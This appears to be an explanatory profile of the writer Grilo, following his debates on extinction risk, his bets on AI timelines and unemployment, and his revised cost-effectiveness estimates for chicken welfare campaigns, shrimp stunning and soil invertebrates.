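He also regards extinction as less of a disaster than most people do. He would be surprised if humans were the most efficient way to increase welfare in the long run, so he doesn't think it would necessarily be bad if AI systems outcompeted them. If an asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs wiped out humanity, he thinks there is a 99.95% chance that an equally capable species would evolve while the Earth remained habitable. Someone who values human survival for its own sake could accept all his probabilities and still give priority to preventing extinction.

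### Is preventing extinction worth an astronomical amount?

Reducing a tiny risk of extinction can still be a priority if the future is valuable enough. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the usual calculation. Based on estimates he had collected, Grilo assumed that each dollar reduces the risk by 2.17 × 10⁻¹³. He put the expected size of the future at 1.40 × 10⁵² lives, mainly because digital people might one day use the resources of much of the universe. Multiplying the two gives 3.04 × 10³⁹ lives saved per dollar, which no other cause could match.

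Grilo accepted that the future has astronomical expected value, and said he had once accepted the conclusion too. He now rejected the multiplication, which assumes that if people avoid extinction, their chance of reaching the best futures rises in proportion. He thought the probability was more likely to move to worlds only slightly better than extinction, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049. He compared this to a pen that goes missing from a desk, which could in theory be millions of kilometres away but is probably somewhere in the house.

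One commenter replied with an algebraic argument. If *p* is the chance of extinction next year, and *U* is the average value of the future given that people survive the year, the future's expected value today is (1 − *p*) × *U*. Lowering *p* by a small amount *dp* raises that expected value by *dp* × *U*. The gain is astronomical when *U* is, unless *dp* is astronomically small.

Grilo answered with an example of 101 possible futures, whose values rise from 0 for extinction to 9, 99, 999 and so on. If preventing extinction moves all of its probability to the future worth 9, the gain is at most 9, however valuable the best futures are. He thought the easiest way to avoid extinction in 2025 would be to postpone it to 2026.

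The commenter asked whether this meant that preventing extinction in one year would raise the risk in later years by just enough to leave the chance of reaching the far future unchanged. Grilo said he thought so. He didn't expect people to get worse at avoiding disasters, but he believed it was much harder to move probability to a vastly better world than to a similar one. He also knew of no intervention whose estimated effects on welfare lasted more than a few centuries.

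This is difficult to defend. If people stop a deadly pandemic this year, it's hard to see why they would be more likely to die out later. Owen Cotton-Barratt similarly argued that averting a person's death adds a lot to their life expectancy, however brief the danger, unless they would have died moments later anyway. Grilo's argument works better for a danger that returns every year. But if such a danger is serious, people probably won't reach a vast future, so *U* isn't astronomical. The commenter thought this was the better reason to accept Grilo's title. Grilo kept his view that the future is astronomically valuable but that no intervention is astronomically cost-effective.

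If he is right, donors should judge work on catastrophes by the same standards as other causes. Grilo argued that they should use standard cost-benefit analysis to assess efforts to reduce deaths from nuclear war. He has also said that he used to focus on the most extreme outcomes but now prefers to count expected deaths. On that measure, preventing a nuclear famine competes with malaria charities. He estimated that corporate campaigns for chickens did far more good than either.

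### Bets on AI

Grilo's bet with Greg Colbourn was partly a way to give more to animals. Colbourn believed that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, was at most five years away and would then have about a 90% chance of causing "doom". In 2024 Grilo paid €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn owes €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. The money will go to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses, and in 2024 he planned to give it to the animal charity The Humane League.

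Grilo calculated that the bet was worthwhile if he could expect at least 60% of the payment, since he could otherwise have invested the €10,000. He expected about 90%, allowing for the risk that Colbourn might not pay. The bet shows that he rejects Colbourn's forecast, but it would have made sense even with a 40% chance of getting nothing, so it is no evidence that the annual risk is as low as one in ten million.

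Zach Stein-Perlman objected that Colbourn had made a bad deal, because he could have borrowed the €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, and that interest on loans secured on his cryptocurrency was about 10% a year and could rise. Even at 15% a year, he would have owed less than €17,000 by January 2028, so Stein-Perlman was probably right about the cost. But Colbourn's main aim was to show publicly how seriously he took the danger, which a private loan wouldn't have done. He also expected his investments to more than double if humanity survived.

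On 19 May 2025 Grilo made a second bet, with the superforecaster David Manheim, that the US unemployment rate in 2027 would stay below 8%, according to the Federal Reserve's economic database. He stands to win $1,000 or lose $2,000, so the bet made sense only if he was more than two-thirds confident of winning. Manheim took the other side partly because he expected AI to advance quickly, but also because he was pessimistic about US economic policy. An ordinary recession could decide the bet, so it is a poor test of their views on AI.

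When Grilo announced it that September, he wrote that he mostly thinks of AI "as normal technology" and offered further bets of up to $10,000 against short timelines. In another exchange, he agreed that biological humans would probably become a smaller and smaller part of the world as AI spreads. But he didn't think this made AI a great risk to them, just as people born after 1960 aren't a great risk to those born earlier. He was still linking to the Colbourn bet in Forum discussions of AI on 1 July 2026.

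## How did his case for helping animals move from chickens to soil invertebrates?

Grilo planned to give Colbourn's €20,000 to The Humane League, one of the main groups behind corporate campaigns for chicken welfare. He has compared these campaigns with GiveWell's top charities since July 2022, and each revision has lowered his estimate of the campaigns' advantage. At the end of 2024 he still thought the campaigns did more than 100 times as much good per dollar as the charities. Less than six months later he was unsure whether the campaigns did more good than harm, because of their effects on tiny animals in the soil.

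### Four estimates for chicken campaigns

| Date | Cost-effectiveness relative to GiveWell's charities | Weight of a chicken's welfare (human = 1) | Disabling pain relative to hurtful pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | 11,600 | 2.41 (mean) | 10 (median) |
| 2023 | 1,790 (broilers) | 0.332 | 100 |
| June 2024 | about 1,500 | 0.332 | 100 |
| November 2024 | 168 (broilers), 462 (hens) | 0.332 | 10 |

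In *Corporate campaigns for chicken welfare are 10,000 times as effective as GiveWell's*, Grilo (2022) made the first estimate by multiplying three averages. He estimated that a dollar spent on these campaigns improved conditions for 45.6 chicken-years, based on an analysis by the researcher Saulius Šimčikas. Each of those years gained the equivalent of 1.37 years of healthy chicken life, and a healthy chicken-year was worth 2.41 healthy human years. The product is 151 healthy human years per dollar, compared with 0.0131 for GiveWell's Maximum Impact Fund.

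Grilo valued a chicken's year at more than twice a person's, which seems strange. The figure is the mean of a very wide distribution, which he built from Luke Muehlhauser's guess that the weight lay between 0.00005 and 10. The median was only 0.0179, and the ratio of the median results was 38.7 instead of 11,600. Grilo argued that the mean could be as low as 0.01 only if there was less than a 1% chance that the weight exceeded 1, and that nobody understood consciousness well enough to be so sure. He preferred the median when he later estimated the risk of extinction from war, and both choices favoured the cause he ended up supporting.

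In 2023, in *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?*, he replaced the earlier figure of 2.41 with 0.332, Rethink Priorities' median welfare range for chickens, which he trusted much more. He said this change was the main reason his estimate fell to 1,790. He also counted only the 15 chicken-years per dollar that Šimčikas had estimated for broiler campaigns, but he assumed a much larger improvement in each chicken-year, which partly offset this.

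By June 2024, when he compared the campaigns with organic eggs, he estimated that they averted 15.0 DALYs per dollar. He had probably also corrected by then for the smaller effect of additional spending. Šimčikas had estimated the average effect of past campaigns, but a donor needs to know what an extra dollar does now, and it does less if campaigners win over the most willing companies first and later victories cost more. Open Philanthropy thought the extra dollar did only about a fifth as much good as Šimčikas's average. A fifth of the 41 chicken-years per dollar estimated for all campaigns, multiplied by the 2023 gain of 2.10 human-years per chicken-year and by 0.870 to allow for ill health, is 15.0.

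In *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, Grilo (2024) kept this cut but treated disabling pain as only 10 times as bad as hurtful pain. With the old weight, the cost-effectiveness of cage-free campaigns would have been 108% of his June figure, and that of broiler campaigns 37%. The new weight reduced these to 31% and 11%. He also added time in pain from problems that the Welfare Footprint Project had left out, counted pleasure, and accounted for the longer lives of slower-growing broilers.

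He kept the weight of excruciating pain at 100,000 times that of hurtful pain, and the result for broilers depends heavily on this. The Welfare Footprint Project's median was about 30 seconds of excruciating pain in a conventional broiler's life, and Grilo raised the project's durations by half, which gives about 45 seconds. On his weights, that is as bad as 52 days of hurtful pain, which is longer than the bird lives.

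In the same post, he compared the campaigns with the Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative, which promotes electrical stunning of farmed shrimp before slaughter. He estimated the initiative's cost-effectiveness at 431 DALYs per dollar, about 43,000 times his figure for GiveWell's charities. Because shrimp are so numerous, helping small animals already ranked above helping chickens in his estimates.

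### From feed to farmland to soil

Grilo had noticed in 2023 that wild animals might matter even more. He estimated that saving a human life in the countries where GiveWell's charities work would increase deforestation, and that this would affect wild insects and other arthropods about 1,150 times as much as saving the life helped people. He didn't know whether the effect was good or bad, and he left wild animals out of the November 2024 estimates for chickens.

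He applied the idea to chicken campaigns on 9 May 2025. The argument has four steps:

1. Slower-growing broilers eat more feed for each kilogram of meat, and cage-free hens eat more for each kilogram of eggs.
2. Farmers need more cropland to grow the feed, and it replaces forest or grassland.
3. Cropland usually has fewer soil animals. In a later version of the model, a square metre of the affected land goes from 4.88 million to 1.36 million.
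4. If those animals have bad lives, having fewer of them is an improvement. If they have good lives, it is a loss.

In *Chicken welfare reforms may be beneficial or harmful accounting for effects on wild arthropods?* (2025), Grilo estimated that the effect on arthropods was 46.2 times as large as the benefit to broilers and 3.39 times as large as the benefit to hens. He added "beneficial or" to the title after a reader's comment, because he thought the chance of harm was close to even.

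### Comparing animals by their neurons

To compare a chicken with an ant or a nematode (a microscopic worm), Grilo needed welfare ranges for animals that Rethink Priorities had not covered. In August 2025, in *Saving human lives cheaply is the most cost-effective way of increasing animal welfare?*, he used a simple formula:

welfare range (human = 1) = (animal's neurons ÷ human neurons)^exponent

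With an exponent of 0, every animal has the same welfare range as a person, and with an exponent of 1, welfare range is proportional to the number of neurons. A chicken has about 221 million neurons, 2,456 times as many as a desert ant, which has about 90,000. Raising that ratio to the power of 0.19 would make a chicken's welfare range 4.4 times an ant's, and an exponent of 0.5 would make it about 50 times an ant's.

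His results depend largely on the choice of exponent. The last three columns give the estimated effect on soil animals as a multiple of the benefit to the hens, broilers or people each programme aims to help.

| Exponent | Chicken's welfare range ÷ ant's | Cage-free campaigns | Broiler campaigns | GiveWell's charities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 4.4 | 77,800 | 1.22 million | 263 million |
| 0.5 | 50 | 1,150 | 18,000 | 610,000 |
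| 1 | 2,460 | 1.48 | 23.3 | 41.5 |

Even with an exponent of 1, the effect on soil animals is larger than the effect on chickens because so many more soil animals are affected. A dollar spent on cage-free campaigns improves 10.8 chicken-years and removes 57.7 million soil-animal-years, or about 5.3 million for each chicken-year.

Grilo chose an exponent of 0.19 because it approximately reproduces the welfare ranges in a book by the philosopher Bob Fischer, who led Rethink Priorities' work on the subject. An exponent of 0.188 explains 78.6% of the variation in those ranges. Grilo himself preferred 0.5 at the time. Adam Shriver had concluded in a report for Rethink Priorities that there was no straightforward evidence that neuron counts predict an animal's capacity for welfare. Grilo accepted that other factors probably matter, but wanted a formula he could extend to new species.

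Extending the fit to nematodes is risky because the animals in the book range only from shrimp to humans, and a good fit among them can't show how to weigh an animal with about 240 neurons. Nematodes account for 93% of the soil effect when the exponent is 0.5. Grilo replied that ants and termites have at least as many neurons as shrimp, so they would still matter if animals with fewer neurons counted for nothing. But when he counted only ants and termites among soil animals, with an exponent of 0.19, the chicken campaigns went from beneficial to harmful because the new farmland in his model had more termites. The harm was 321 times the benefit to broilers and 20.4 times the benefit to hens.

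### Beef and saving lives

In 2025 Grilo's best guess was that soil animals have bad lives, so he favoured whatever increased farmland most cheaply. In August he recommended the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, run by the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research. He estimated that by saving human lives, the fund increased demand for food, and therefore farmland, enough to remove 5.07 billion soil-animal-years per dollar.

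That October he also argued for changes in diet that use more land, such as eating more beef. He calculated that an extra kilogram of beef means 3.09 more days of life for a cow and 1.39 billion fewer soil-animal-years. If soil animals have good lives, which he thought almost as likely as bad ones, both recommendations would do enormous harm by his own estimates.

### The challenge to animal charity evaluators

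Several organisations already used Rethink Priorities' welfare ranges to compare farmed animals with people. In *Debate*, Grilo (2025) argued that these organisations should either consider soil animals or explain why they did not. He named Ambitious Impact, Animal Charity Evaluators, the Animal Welfare Fund and Rethink Priorities.

Joey Savoie, who runs Ambitious Impact, had told Grilo that such estimates were not robust enough to change his mind. Savoie cited Holden Karnofsky's essay on expected values, which Grilo had summarised on the Forum in 2022. Grilo agreed that people should give weak evidence less weight, but said they should also hold their starting view less firmly when they know little, and nobody knows much about the welfare of mites.

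The discussion then turned to whether nematodes are sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. Grilo had used Rethink Priorities' estimate of a 6.8% probability. Laura Duffy, who worked on the estimates, explained that the figure depended largely on her off-the-cuff reading of "probably not sentient" as 10% to 35%. Other people whose views went into it had put the probability below 1% or 2%. She and Fischer said they had never meant their method for such simple animals. Grilo thought the true probability was above 6.8%, and quoted the philosopher Kristin Andrews on experiments in which nematodes learn by association and respond more slowly to heat after being given morphine.

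Duffy's explanation removes much of the reason to trust the 6.8%, but a lower probability doesn't settle the question. In an illustration, Fischer assumed a 0.5% chance of sentience and got a welfare range of 0.00027. Grilo pointed out that this was still about 42 times the figure he had used.

Duffy and Nick Laing, another commenter, objected more fundamentally that the argument was a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous benefit overrides every ordinary consideration. Laing put the chance that these animals are sentient below 1 in 10,000, which he thought was too low to act on. Grilo compared acting on such a small chance to wearing a seat belt, which people do on short trips even though the risk of dying in a crash is around 3 in a billion per kilometre. The comparison is of limited help because the risk of driving can be estimated reliably from road deaths,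 and there is no similar record to show whether worms have feelings.

Laing also thought that nematodes, if sentient, probably have good lives, since most of them just go about their business. Michael St Jules argued that pesticides may kill insects more painfully than natural causes do, so even someone who thinks insects' lives are bad can't be sure that more cropland helps. Grilo replied that not knowing whether an effect is good or bad is no reason to leave it out. In his example, a programme certainly gives farmed animals one extra year of healthy life, but it also has a 30% chance of taking 1,000 such years from soil animals and a 20% chance of giving them 1,000. The expected result is a loss of about 99 years.

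Other advocates think that victories for larger animals must come first, because the public already has some sympathy for them. Grilo asked whether these advocates would choose the same programmes if soil animals were the only sentient ones. If they would not, he doubted that helping hens was the best way to help mites. He later quoted Lewis Bollard's observation that progress for pets in the United States had not led to progress for farmed animals. However, a laboratory that learns to measure the welfare of farmed insects could move on to studying ants more easily than a dog charity could move on to reforming pig farms.

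Laing added that he isn't only a utilitarian. Someone who believes in duties may think that people owe more to the hens they put in cages than to mites they affect by accident. Grilo answered that the numbers are so large that effects on soil animals would determine the result even if utilitarianism had only 10% of the weight. Duffy rejected any method that lets one theory dominate in this way. More data on soil animals can't settle that disagreement. Laing did agree with Grilo's main request, that an organisation that uses the welfare ranges for larger animals should explain why it ignores smaller ones.

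### Hive and the podcast

Grilo also shared the posts on the Slack workspace of Hive, an online community for people who help farmed animals. In August 2025 Kevin Xia, Hive's managing director, asked him to stop after six posts in three months. Xia said the posts were similar, drew little engagement and were frequent enough to conflict with Hive's rules on self-promotion. Xia still welcomed new posts on the subject if they were different enough.

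In *Should I have been asked to stop posting about soil animals on Hive's Slack?*, Grilo (2025) said he would set a higher bar for restricting content, especially content that counters groupthink. He accepted that the controversial subject wasn't the reason for the request, since Hive's newsletter had shared five of the six posts. He thanked Xia for handling the matter well, and Xia praised his "exceptional moral seriousness". Jason, a commenter, sided with Xia but suggested a pause followed by a limit on how often Grilo could post about the topic. Other readers worried that the idea of helping soil animals would make animal advocates look absurd.

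As of spring 2026, Grilo had written 19 of the 27 posts on the Forum's *Soil invertebrates* topic page. The others include a debate with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog and a February 2026 podcast, *How should we think about impacts on numerous creatures?* (Whipple, 2026). Grilo and the podcast's host, Elijah Whipple, discussed whether human effects on wild animals cancel out and what would be convincing evidence of sentience in animals very unlike people.

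### From changing land use to research

By November 2025 Grilo no longer recommended changing land use. In *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?* (Grilo, 2025), he wrote that he had little idea whether the High Impact Philanthropy Fund, or any other way of changing land use, made animals better or worse off. He wanted research on the lives of soil animals instead. A reader named Shloka gave him another reason for doubt by noting that intensive farming may favour nematodes that breed fast and die in large numbers, so a change in land use could alter which nematodes live there as well as how many.

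He could no longer be confident even about stunning shrimp. He estimated that if the cost of stunning led shoppers to replace just 0.0374% of the affected shrimp with farmed fish, the change in feed crops would matter more to soil animals than the stunning did to the shrimp. Jim Buhler objected that this figure was far too precise, because one shrimp might matter astronomically more than one soil animal. Grilo at first defended it as his best guess. In January 2026 he agreed that he had underestimated the uncertainty, and made comparing welfare across species his main research priority. He had also become more pessimistic about studying soil animals alone, because soil contains about 600 million times as many bacteria and archaea as nematodes.

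In March 2026 he returned to chickens, this time with separate estimates for ants and termites. He estimated that each extra hen-year in a barn or aviary changed the time lived by soil ants by 364 to 10,500 years, and by termites by 2,280 to 16,500 years, depending on the habitat that cropland replaced. On the welfare ranges in Fischer's book, these effects would far outweigh the benefit to the hen. But with an exponent of 2, one chicken would count for as much as 6 million ants, and the benefit to the hen would be larger.

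He also accepted that he had probably got the direction wrong. Better conditions make eggs and chicken more expensive, so people buy less of them, and total cropland may shrink. He concluded that he did not know whether chicken reforms raise or lower total welfare.

He has since raised his preferred exponent from 0.5 to 1. In a comment on a series of posts that Dawn Drescher published in April 2026, he estimated that GiveWell's charities affect soil invertebrates 41.5 times as much as they help people. Across exponents from 0 to 2, all of which he considers reasonable, the ratio ranges from about 0.00001 to 10.9 billion. He now recommends research on the welfare of soil animals and microorganisms and, above all, on how to compare welfare across species. He would fund either kind of research before programmes that reduce the pain of farmed invertebrates at slaughter.

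Grilo's top recommendation for donors who want to help invertebrates is the Arthropoda Foundation, which funds studies of insect and shrimp welfare. He has given it a few thousand dollars, and in November 2025 he ranked it first in the Forum's Donation Election. Fischer, who helps choose its grants, had argued in the comments on *To a first approximation, all farmed animals are bugs* (Fischer, 2025) that the evidence on mites and nematodes is too thin for anyone to assign meaningful probabilities. He preferred to start with well-studied farmed insects, where research can bring immediate improvements and develop ways of measuring welfare. Grilo replied that comparing shrimp with people also involves a lot of guesswork, and that thin evidence is a reason to do more research. But he agreed that Fischer's approach made sense, and said this was why he had ranked the foundation first.

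Mal Graham, who makes grants with Fischer, said the foundation would run a funding round on soil invertebrates if interested donors paid for it. At the time, donors had at least informally reserved much of its grant money for farmed insects and shrimp.
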